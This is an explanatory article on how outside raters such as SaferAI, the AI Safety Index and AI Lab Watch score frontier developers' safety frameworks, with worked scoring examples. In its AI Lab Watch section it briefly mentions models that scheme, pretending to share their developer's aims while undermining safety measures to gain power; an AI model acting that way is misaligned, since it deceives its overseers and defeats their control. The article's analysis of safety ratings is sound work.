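# Graded scales and partial credit in ratings of how frontier AI developers manage risk

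## What lies between a yes/no checklist and an expert's free judgment?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published a safety framework, a policy on how the developer identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from these models. The risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over an AI system. A typical framework describes how capable a model would have to be before it became dangerous, and lists the safeguards the developer intends to have ready by then.

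Companies write these documents themselves, and so far mostly by choice. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers signed a voluntary pledge to produce them. Not all developers have one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes a rating of AI companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not.

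### Why outsiders rate safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are long, they use different terms, and developers revise them. Reading them side by side is therefore a slow way to find out whether Meta's framework is stricter than OpenAI's, or whether this year's version is weaker than last year's. A rating scores every framework on the same criteria, such as whether the developer has defined how much risk it will tolerate.

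The Future of Life Institute also wants its ratings to change what companies do. Competition may reward profit over safety, and the institute hopes that a public comparison will create reputational pressure to put safety first. In July 2026, the institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. The news site Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

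### What a rating can draw on

The simplest evidence is the frameworks, reports accompanying new models, research papers and policy statements that developers publish. Anyone can read these and compare them with the score. Assessors can also question the companies directly. For the AI Safety Index, the institute's staff sent a 35-question survey, and five of the nine companies answered. The institute prints their answers in an appendix.

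Staff interviews and confidential evidence, such as internal test results or security audits, can reveal whether a company follows its own policy, but outsiders who cannot see this material have to take the score on trust.

Assessors who rely on public material face a different problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling a company that discloses little from one that does little. Contact with the companies can therefore change a score considerably. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly rating of what AI companies disclose. In 2025, its researchers sent each company its provisional score, and the companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 18.9 out of 100 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, almost a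 quarter of the average final score.

### Some terms

A binary indicator is a criterion that an assessor marks as either met or not met. Partial credit allows a score between zero and full marks when a developer partly meets the criterion, as in the AI Lab Watch scorecard.

An ordinal scale is a set of ordered levels with unknown distances between them. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because the runner in second place may be one second or ten minutes behind the winner. Each level can have a level descriptor, also called an anchor, which is a written description of the evidence that earns that level. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, expresses its levels as percentages, and the Centre for the Governance of AI has proposed a rubric that runs from A to F. Such scales descend from maturity models, which use ordered levels to describe how systematically an organisation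 carries out a practice.

Checkability and adequacy both matter when comparing these methods. Checkability is how easily an outsider with the same evidence can confirm or refute a score. Adequacy is whether a practice is good enough for the risk it is meant to control. Because adequacy is a property of the practice, even a fully checkable score may not show whether the practice would work.

### The checklist end: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

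*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 binary indicators, with one point for each indicator met. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was 40.69.

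Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. Using this guidance, two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator. They gave the same score in 89.4% of 1,300 cases, the highest inter-rater agreement in the three editions so far, and settled the other 138 by discussion.

The index measures transparency, so it would be unfair to expect it to measure safety, but it does show what yes/no questions leave out. One indicator reads "Are risk thresholds disclosed?", where a risk threshold is the level at which a risk calls for a specified response. A company that publishes recklessly high thresholds can earn the same point as one that publishes cautious thresholds. For certain indicators, a company can also earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. That rule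 is sensible for a transparency index, because the reader learns where the information is, but it would be strange for an index of risk management.

The team has partly remedied this by making the questions stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues saw little use in descriptions as broad as "text generation", so the new version requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. A yes/no question can therefore include some judgment of quality, if someone makes that judgment beforehand and writes it into the question.

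Stricter questions give zero to everything below the new bar, including honest partial efforts, and make scores harder to compare over time. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and the team reads this as a real decline in transparency. It cites some direct reversals. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and no longer does. But only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and the set of companies also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from companies disclosing less.

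### The judgment end: the AI Safety Index

In the AI Safety Index, an indicator is a set of facts about the companies that staff compile for reviewers. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks. Seven experts, including computer science professors and AI governance specialists, each graded the domains that matched their expertise. In each domain, a reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator and gives each company one letter grade. Staff convert the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and average them.

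The reviewers have some guidance. Their grading sheets include a scale based on absolute standards of performance, so that they do not simply rank the companies against each other. The sheets also summarise relevant laws and codes, but the Future of Life Institute does not treat that summary as a rubric and encourages reviewers to use their own judgment.

For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The reviewers commented mostly on whether the frameworks are adequate. They objected that thresholds are rarely quantitative, that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that nobody at Google DeepMind has clear authority to make the decisions. The other four companies have no framework, so a list of questions about frameworks would presumably give them all nothing. The reviewers gave DeepSeek and Mistral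 an F, but they gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− because these two have dedicated safety teams.

Outsiders can check the evidence and the last step of the arithmetic, since both are public. For example, OpenAI's overall average is 2.28, which the scorecard shows as a C but one line of the report's text gives as a C+. A C+ begins at 2.3, and the scorecard rounds down elsewhere (Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C+ although it is closer to a B−), so the C+ for OpenAI is evidently a mistake. Readers cannot tell whether the reviewers behind an average agreed or differed widely, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the evidence as they see fit and keeping the grades consistent.

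### Example: scoring a clause about pausing

A developer's safety framework contains the following sentence: "We may consider pausing development if risks become unacceptable."

The sentence is invented, but a similar case has occurred in practice. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index criticised Anthropic for replacing a commitment to pause unilaterally with mere consideration of a pause, on conditions that depend on what competitors do.

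A binary indicator might ask, "Does the framework address pausing development?" The answer is yes, and a critic can confirm it by finding the sentence, but the reader learns only that the subject comes up. If the indicator instead asks, "Does the framework commit the developer to pausing at a defined threshold?", the answer is no. This is nearly as easy to confirm, since the framework's "may consider" commits the developer to nothing, but the developer now gets the same zero as a competitor whose framework never mentions pausing. A critic will have little to say about either score and could more usefully challenge the choice of question.

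With partial credit, the assessor keeps the stricter question and awards half a mark. The reader learns that the framework contains something relevant but falls short. A critic may object that even a quarter mark seems generous for the clause, and unless the assessor has written down a rule, there is nothing to check the score against. The half mark is also ambiguous, because a framework might receive it for a firm promise to pause without a threshold or for an exact threshold without a promise.

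**On a five-level described scale.** The assessor uses descriptors such as these:

| Level | Descriptor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The framework does not mention pausing. |
| 1 | The framework mentions pausing as an option, with no commitment and no defined trigger. |
| 2 | The framework contains either a commitment to pause or a defined trigger, but not both. |
| 3 | The framework commits the developer to pausing at a defined trigger. |
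| 4 | As level 3, and the framework also names who decides and sets conditions for resuming. |

The clause earns level 1 because "may consider" is not a commitment and "unacceptable" is not a defined trigger. The developer can decide later what "unacceptable" means. A critic who thinks the clause deserves level 2 has to show that one of these two readings is wrong, which narrows the dispute to a few words. The reader can look up what the framework lacks, and the developer can see what would earn the next level. Level 2 still covers two different failings, as the half mark did, although its descriptor makes that plain. And because the levels are ordinal, a rater can't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4.

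Under free grading, one expert gives the clause a D because the developer has kept complete discretion and will be under commercial pressure when the decision arises. Another gives it a C because the same developer has delayed a release before and has a board with real power to intervene. Both answer the question the reader probably cares about most, which is whether the clause is good enough. They also use evidence from outside the clause, which assessors using the other three methods could not consider. How much this evidence should count is a matter of opinion, but a critic can check whether the delay happened and whether the board has that power, provided the experts publish their reasons along with their grades.

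The methods also respond differently to a change in the text. Suppose the developer revises the sentence to "We will pause development if risks become unacceptable." The framework still passes the lenient yes/no question and still fails the strict one, because the threshold remains undefined. It may well keep the same half mark. The clause moves from level 1 to level 2 on the described scale. An expert grading freely might raise the grade, or might object that a promise with no defined trigger is worth very little. The opposite revision, from "will pause" to "may consider pausing", resembles the retreat that reviewers reported in 2026, which an assessor using only the lenient question would have missed.

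### The central question

The described scale works well on this one clause, because a critic can check the level against the text and the level reflects something about quality. But the scale still depends on judgment. Whoever wrote the descriptors decided that a commitment and a trigger matter most and that a named decision-maker can wait until level 4, and an expert might reasonably disagree. A developer could also reach level 3 by setting a precise trigger so high that no model would ever meet it. Requiring an "appropriate" trigger could close that gap, but each assessor would then have to decide what is appropriate, and two assessors with the same document might again give different scores. The central question about graded scales is whether described levels can remain as checkable as yes/no items while also capturing whether a practice is good enough.

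## How does SaferAI turn a safety framework into a percentage?

SaferAI, based in France, published its first ratings of AI developers in October 2024. It graded them from 0 to 5 on three dimensions of risk management, using everything the companies had made public. A grade above 4 counted as strong, and SaferAI wrote in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that every company was still far from that level.

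SaferAI's current scheme, which gives percentages, came out in July 2025. Its verdict was much the same as the earlier one, that even companies known for their interest in safety were nowhere near strong risk management, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how the scheme works. It scores 12 developers on 65 criteria and gives quotations from the framework, reasoning and suggestions for improvement for each of the 780 scores.

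The third version of SaferAI's paper, from 2026, still has 65 criteria, but some developers have revised their frameworks since SaferAI scored them. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the published scores do not reflect the February 2026 version, in which Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment.

### Why SaferAI reads only the frameworks

For the 2024 ratings, SaferAI considered developers' safety frameworks, research papers, and the system cards they publish with new models. It now considers only the safety frameworks, for three reasons.

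A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a paper or model card may describe something the developer did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems that nobody has listed in advance. If a developer's current framework does not mention such a practice, SaferAI cannot tell whether the developer still does it. Developers also publish very different amounts, so counting everything they publish could favour the larger ones. Model cards vary in detail even between two models from the same company, so they are hard to score consistently.

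Scoring only the framework makes the scores easier to check, because a critic who doubts that a commitment is missing has to search one document rather than a company's entire output. But SaferAI can no longer give credit for good practice described elsewhere, and it takes the framework's promises at face value. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but a reader of the framework could not learn that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card.

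Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a developer that does a lot to manage risk but writes little about it, and overrate one that writes a lot but does little. They argue that the criteria cover practices developers ought to document publicly. This is a good reason to give a thin document a low score, but a weaker reason to call that score a rating of the company.

### The criteria and their checklists

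SaferAI took its criteria from a 2025 risk management framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI calls the criteria an aspirational benchmark. They describe what those industries would regard as standard, whether or not an AI developer could achieve it today, so a score of 30% is not comparable to 30% on a school exam.

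The criteria belong to four dimensions, and each dimension makes up a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers which risks the developer considers, whether it looks for unknown ones, and whether it works out step by step how a risk could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the developer will accept, and the thresholds that put this limit into practice.
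- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves and the monitoring that shows whether they still work.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, oversight by the board, culture and transparency.

Each dimension has criteria and sub-criteria, each weighted by how important SaferAI thinks it is. In risk governance, for example, decision-making counts for 25%, culture for 10% and transparency for 5%.

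Each criterion has a short checklist. The one on pausing has three items. The developer should commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot show that the required safeguards are in place. It should also describe how it would pause before the risk becomes unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

The assessor compares the framework with the checklist and then chooses a level from a scale that is the same for all 65 criteria. Individual checklist items do not carry points. A few checklists limit which level the assessor can choose. For example, on the criterion for whether security measures are sufficient, a developer can earn partial credit for having a process to gather proof, but it cannot get more than 50% without providing the proof, or at least evidence, in advance.

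Some criteria can also be scored in more than one way, and SaferAI uses the highest result. For the security measures that protect a model from theft, the usual score combines how precisely the developer defines the measures (60%) with its proof that they are sufficient (40%). OpenAI scores 50% and 25% on these, which gives 40%. If a developer scored higher than this combination for having outsiders verify its security, SaferAI would use the verification score alone. SaferAI reasons that developers can reach the same objective by different methods and shouldn't lose marks for their choice. Outside verification has not yet raised any developer's score for security measures or for safeguards against misuse. No developer scores above 25% for verification of either, and those that reach 25% score higher by the usual method.

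### The seven levels

| Level | Gist of the descriptor |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject. |
| 10% | The framework barely acknowledges the subject and gives almost no detail. |
| 25% | The framework gives limited information. The developer has begun to think about implementation. |
| 50% | The framework gives a decent amount of information. There is evidence of partial implementation and a structured approach, with important gaps. |
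| 75% | The framework gives substantial detail. Implementation appears thorough, with minor gaps, and the approach shows expertise. |
| 90% | The framework gives comprehensive detail. Implementation appears complete, robust and mature, and the approach shows mastery. |
| 100% | The developer meets the criterion to the highest possible standard, with exemplary implementation. |

SaferAI spaces the levels more closely at the ends of the scale than in the middle because it thinks separating silence from a bare mention takes more precision than separating two middling efforts. A developer therefore gains 10 points for mentioning a subject at all and 25 points for moving from a partial treatment to a moderate one. SaferAI chose these distances, and the levels are ordinal even though they are written as percentages.

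Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp and that reasonable assessors might disagree. The boundary between 10% and 25% can be unclear too. The invented clause from the previous section, "We may consider pausing development if risks become unacceptable," mentions pausing but gives no details, which suggests 10%. However, it also shows that the developer has thought about when it might pause, which could justify 25%. The checklist shows what is missing but does not settle which level is right.

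To reduce such differences, one researcher did the initial scoring for the first three dimensions and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The team also published its reasons and suggestions for improvement, which together run to more than 100,000 words. A developer that objects to its 25% score can therefore see which sentences SaferAI relied on and what it thought was missing.

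### What "may consider" costs

SaferAI gives "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". One purpose of a framework is to settle what the developer will do before a risk arises, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan. The word "may" leaves the plan undecided. For some criteria, SaferAI also gives credit for outside audits. An auditor who checks what a company does can hold it to account even without a firm public promise.

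SaferAI lowered the scores of two developers that weakened the wording of commitments in their frameworks while it was scoring them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In August, it wrote that it "may" give outside testers access to fuller versions of its publications and "may notify" law enforcement. Its scores for outside verification, auditing, escalation and information sharing fell. Google DeepMind had written that it "will" update a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. In the next version of its framework, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI lowered the company's score for monitoring safeguards.

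SaferAI does not say how many levels any of these scores fell, and it applies no fixed deduction for the word "may". A hedged passage can still do fairly well if it is detailed. OpenAI lists potential safeguards against misuse and warns readers not to treat the list as definitive. SaferAI notes the lack of commitment but gives OpenAI 50% for how precisely it defines its safeguards, a level that no developer exceeds. Stelling and colleagues even quote Google DeepMind's weakened sentence about safety cases when they explain why the company has the highest score of all for monitoring safeguards.

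In their discussion of the results, Stelling and colleagues give four developers 50% for the criterion on pausing, though the developers' commitments differ considerably. OpenAI will "halt further development" at its most dangerous capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic, in the policy that SaferAI scored, would pause the training of more capable models. Meta will stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which Stelling and colleagues call heavily hedged. The written reasons show that xAI has promised much less than OpenAI, which a reader could not tell from the percentage alone.

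### From three criteria to a dimension score

OpenAI's score for risk analysis and evaluation shows how the scores move up the tree. One of the two branches of this dimension concerns risk tolerance, which is the most risk that a developer is willing to accept. Three criteria cover how the developer defines it:

- **A tolerance in words: 50%.** OpenAI describes outcomes that it implicitly treats as unacceptable, such as a model that helps people create a dangerous new pathogen. It also defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it does not state the most risk it would accept, and it does not tie its capability thresholds explicitly to this definition.
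- **A tolerance with probabilities: 10%.** OpenAI gives no probabilities. SaferAI awards 10% because the definition of severe harm shows some awareness of measurement.
- **A tolerance that multiplies severity by probability: 0%.** An example would be a limit of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI has nothing of this kind, and neither does any other developer.

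The three criteria count equally, so OpenAI's average is 20%. This average counts for 80% of the score for setting a tolerance. The remaining 20% depends on whether the developer consults the public or regulators, and whether it justifies accepting more risk than other industries do. OpenAI gets 0% for both, so its score for setting a tolerance is 80% of 20%, or 16%.

The other branch covers how the developer puts its tolerance into practice. SaferAI looks for thresholds on two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as how well a model performs on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator is a measurable sign that safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. If a model crosses a risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching control threshold. In the appendix, OpenAI scores 33% for its risk indicators and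 32% for its control indicators, which count for 30% each. It scores 25% for showing that the pairs keep risk below its tolerance and 25% for its policy on pausing, which count for 20% each. SaferAI reports the total as 29%.

Setting a tolerance counts for 35% of the dimension and putting it into practice for 65%:

35% × 16 + 65% × 29 = 24.45

SaferAI prints 25%, because the 29 is closer to 29.6 before rounding, but the main results give OpenAI 28%. The difference comes from the criterion on pausing, which is scored 25% in the appendix table and 50% in the written reasons. This one-level difference on a single criterion changes the score for the whole dimension by about three points.

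Changing one grade affects the overall score much less than the dimension score, because each dimension counts for only a quarter of the total. If OpenAI persuaded SaferAI to raise its grade for stating a risk tolerance in words from 50% to 75%, its dimension score would rise by 2.3 points and its overall score by 0.6. A difference of one level can therefore greatly change what a reader believes about OpenAI's risk tolerance while hardly affecting its place in the ranking.

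The scoring also favours tolerances expressed in numbers. A developer that described its tolerance perfectly, but only in words, would earn full marks on the first criterion and nothing on the other two. Even with perfect scores for consultation and justification, it could not get more than 47% for setting a tolerance. Someone who believes that nobody can yet put honest probabilities on AI catastrophes would say this penalises developers for being candid. SaferAI holds that numbers are standard practice in the industries it takes as its model.

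### Results for twelve developers

| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
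| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

No developer reaches 50% in any dimension. Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of the rest, with Anthropic leading on treatment and governance and OpenAI on identification and analysis. xAI scores average on analysis and almost zero on treatment, because it names thresholds but says very little about safeguards. Other ratings order some of these companies differently, partly because they are based on more than the framework.

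G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, comes third. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. People who know the criteria are well placed to write a document that meets them, so G42's rank deserves some caution. But its best marks are easy to check, with 90% for having a management committee dedicated to risk and 90% for committing to annual external audits.

Some of the low scores are for things that hardly any developer does. Every developer gets 0% or 10% for looking for unknown risks before releasing a model. All twelve get 0% on the criterion of promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%. Such criteria lower every developer's total but do little to distinguish one developer from another.

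Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a developer could get by copying its competitors. They take the highest score any developer achieved on each criterion and combine these scores with the usual weights. In their results, the peer ceiling is 51%, almost three times the median. The abstract gives 54%, which seems to be the figure that follows the method. The 51% uses a ceiling of 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, which is OpenAI's own score for that dimension. Combining the best scores for the dimension's two branches in the appendix, 23% and 48%, gives a ceiling of 39% for the dimension and 54% overall.

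Either figure suggests that developers could do considerably better without inventing new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from banking, aviation and nuclear power, which have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but that nobody may yet know how to do good risk analysis for frontier AI.

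They point out a weakness in the peer ceiling. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a developer outside the five they regard as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leaders may have something to learn from the others, but a company whose models are far from dangerous can also make generous promises more easily, because it may never have to act on them.

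### Does the percentage measure detail or adequacy?

Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework contains commitments, not whether the commitments are any good, which they acknowledge is the main limit of their scheme. As in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, thresholds can earn credit even if they are far too high. A developer could also promise outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. To detect such failings, SaferAI would need internal documents and evidence on how well the safeguards work.

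SaferAI's level descriptors refer to implementation from 25% upwards, and at 90% the implementation should appear complete, robust and mature. Semafor reported that 100% means a company has implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion. But an assessor who reads only frameworks can see only how completely a developer has described a practice, and has to take its implementation on trust.

SaferAI scores, for example, how precisely companies define their security measures. Amazon scores highest, at 90%, with a description that fills nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI writes that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", gives no details and gets 0%. It would still get 0% if it had the same security as Amazon but kept the details private. The criterion measures detail, so almost anyone with the two documents could confirm the scores.

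SaferAI scores the schedule for repeating safety tests in much the same way. Anthropic gets 100% because it sets intervals by both time and the computing power used in training. Naver gets 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. The checklist also calls for clear reasons for the chosen frequency, but it sets no minimum frequency and mentions six months only as an example. SaferAI can therefore reward Naver for being exact without deciding whether a sixfold increase is too long to wait.

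The references to expertise and mastery are harder to check. OpenAI gets 75% for the targets that its safeguards against misuse have to meet. It distinguishes between a model that resists attempts to get around its refusals, monitoring that catches harmful use, and access restricted to trusted users. SaferAI praises the "nuance and expertise" in this, although it finds the wording vague and notes that OpenAI sets no such targets for its most dangerous capability level. A critic can confirm that the three targets are there, but whether they show enough expertise to outweigh the vagueness is a matter of judgment, and another specialist might well have given 50%. Judging expertise comes closer to judging adequacy than counting details does, but the assessor is still judging how well the developer understands the problem.

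SaferAI comes closest to assessing adequacy in four of its checklist criteria. These require the developer to show that its pairs of thresholds keep risk below its tolerance, and that its security measures, its safeguards against misuse and its measures against loss of control are sufficient. Together the four criteria normally make up about 8% of the overall score, and no developer scores above 50% on any of them. Even here, SaferAI scores the developer's written argument and does not test the safeguards. But an explanation of why the measures are sufficient gives critics reasoning to challenge, which a list of measures does not.

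The first of these criteria also contains a policy judgment that a developer should measure its safeguards against its own risk tolerance, not against what competitors do. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, under conditions that include keeping its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. SaferAI counts this clause against OpenAI even though it is detailed and clear. Someone who thinks a company achieves little by holding back alone might have scored it differently.

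Elsewhere, SaferAI uses several criteria to judge whether an arrangement is adequate. OpenAI gets 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, because the framework describes the group's duties clearly. But OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the group, which reviewers for the AI Safety Index objected to, among other things. SaferAI scores that under a separate criterion, on whether anyone can challenge management, and gives OpenAI 50%. The weakness does count, but a reader who looks only at the 90% would think the arrangement was nearly perfect.

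A developer can score well on risk tolerance by stating its tolerance in detail, even if it tolerates far too much risk. For example, a developer could announce that it will accept a one in ten chance per year of causing a million deaths, for every risk it covers. Because this states a severity and a probability, it would meet the checklists for all three criteria on defining a tolerance. The developer could get 80% for setting a tolerance, where OpenAI gets 16%. The criterion that would count against it is the one on justifying more risk than other industries accept, which carries less than 1% of the overall score. Such a high tolerance would also make it easier for the developer to show that its safeguards keep risk below that level.

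SaferAI has a reasonable answer to this. Developers that state no tolerance still accept some level of risk, but it is implicit in the safeguards they choose, which makes it hard for outsiders to object to. Everybody could see a published figure as reckless as this one. The high score would correctly measure how openly the developer had stated its position, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as a measure of safety.

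## How does partial credit work in AI Lab Watch and similar scorecards?

AI Lab Watch is a website that rates AI companies on what they do to prevent catastrophes. Like SaferAI, it gives percentages, but it bases them on public information about a company's conduct as well as its promises. The scores are the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, whose *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) described the project at its launch on 30 April 2024 as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me".

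A year later, Stein-Perlman (2025) replaced the scorecard, and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he had redone the content from scratch. AI Lab Watch's newsletter also announced a companion site about the tests companies run for dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the scorecard in September 2025, so its scores are now a historical record.

### Categories and weights

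The rebuilt scorecard has seven categories, each with a short statement of what companies should do:

- Risk assessment: test whether models have dangerous capabilities or are close to having them. This includes uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.
- Scheming risk prevention: prepare for models that pretend to share their developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power.
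- Boosting safety research: do research on extreme risks, publish it, and give outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models.
- Misuse prevention: prepare to stop customers from using more capable models to cause a catastrophe.
- Preparation for extreme security: prepare to protect models and code from the world's most capable hackers.
- Risk information sharing: tell others about incidents, risks and capabilities.
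- Planning: plan for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that safety is difficult.

The scores on 13 July 2025 were as follows.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
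| Safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Each category contains several criteria. Stein-Perlman weighted the categories and criteria by how important they were for safety at the time and by how much a score on the criteria revealed about a company.

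Security shows why he considered signal when weighting categories. Some readers of the 2024 scorecard thought its security scores were backwards, because Google has much more experience protecting its systems than OpenAI or Anthropic. He shared their impression of Google, but replied that it was hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria and public information. A category that is this hard to measure may deserve a modest weight even if it matters enormously.

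The drawback is that a single weight doesn't show why it is low. Security's 12% could mean that security matters less than risk assessment, or that outsiders can see less of it. A critic of the 12% would have to argue about importance in the first case and about evidence in the second.

Readers can at least check the final step, which is a weighted average. For Anthropic:

27% × 44 + 21% × 3 + 14% × 68 + 12% × 12 + 12% × 3 + 8% × 35 + 6% × 14 = 27.47

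AI Lab Watch rounds Anthropic's weighted total to 27%. Risk assessment and safety research contribute 21.4 of those points. Scheming has the second-largest weight but adds only 0.6, because Anthropic scores 3% for it. Scheming, misuse and security together make up 45% of the total weight, but no company scores above 12% in any of them. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the other four categories, regardless of how important Stein-Perlman considered these three.

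### From the evidence to a fraction

The category scores are harder to retrace. Google DeepMind's 8% for scheming is the best in its row, but the front page doesn't show the criteria or the reason for the fraction, so readers have to click through to the details. The 8% could be full marks on one minor criterion or slight credit on several, and a reader who disagreed with the score would have different objections in each case.

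One criterion in the 2024 scorecard was whether companies let third parties test their models for dangerous capabilities. A reader pointed out that Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to a model before release. Stein-Perlman replied that Google DeepMind shouldn't get too much credit, because the institute had seen only a version with safety training and filters. That is a good reason to withhold full marks, since filters can hide what the underlying model can do. But it doesn't settle whether the company should get 25% or 50%, and his reply gave no figure.

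Another criterion concerned how companies release their most powerful models. A company could satisfy it by keeping a model on its own servers, or by letting anyone download the model as long as it had set a specific test result that would make it stop doing so. But other criteria in the same category required safeguards that a company can't enforce once people run the model on their own computers. A company with a careful policy on open release could therefore satisfy the first criterion and still lose marks on the others. Stein-Perlman accepted that his site contradicted itself here.

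One of those safeguards was checking customers' identities. A reader objected that such checks weren't worthwhile while models posed little risk. Stein-Perlman agreed that a company should also get credit for being prepared to introduce them once its models reached a certain level of capability or risk, as long as that level wasn't too high. He doubted that the change would affect any company's score at the time.

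The change would be fairer to companies with good plans, but assessors would have to judge which levels were too high. Another reader thought that companies should never earn credit for readiness alone, at least on security, because it is hard to imagine how a company could show convincingly that it could become secure later.

A more hostile critic objected to the choice of criteria, a problem that more precise fractions wouldn't have fixed. He thought the scorecard focused on AI systems that escape human control while claiming to cover extreme risks in general. It also gave a company twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors) as for red-teaming, which he thought outsiders could actually assess. Another reader asked for a way to try different weights, and Stein-Perlman offered to make a spreadsheet.

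### What does 37% mean?

In his May 2025 announcement, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the website had so many numbers in that case. The presentation seemed to him to focus much more on the scores than on the information.

Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He knew of no way to make them less prominent while preserving their value, and he thought more cautious alternatives would not convey real information. Oliver Habryka, who had done some of the site's design, added that without the numbers readers would face a huge amount of prose. The numbers let readers start with an unusually high or low score, or with a row in which companies differ widely.

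Anders Lindström liked the breakdown but asked for the percentages to be removed because he considered them guesswork. When other readers disagreed, he asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and said he was interested to know. Three months later, nobody in the thread had answered.

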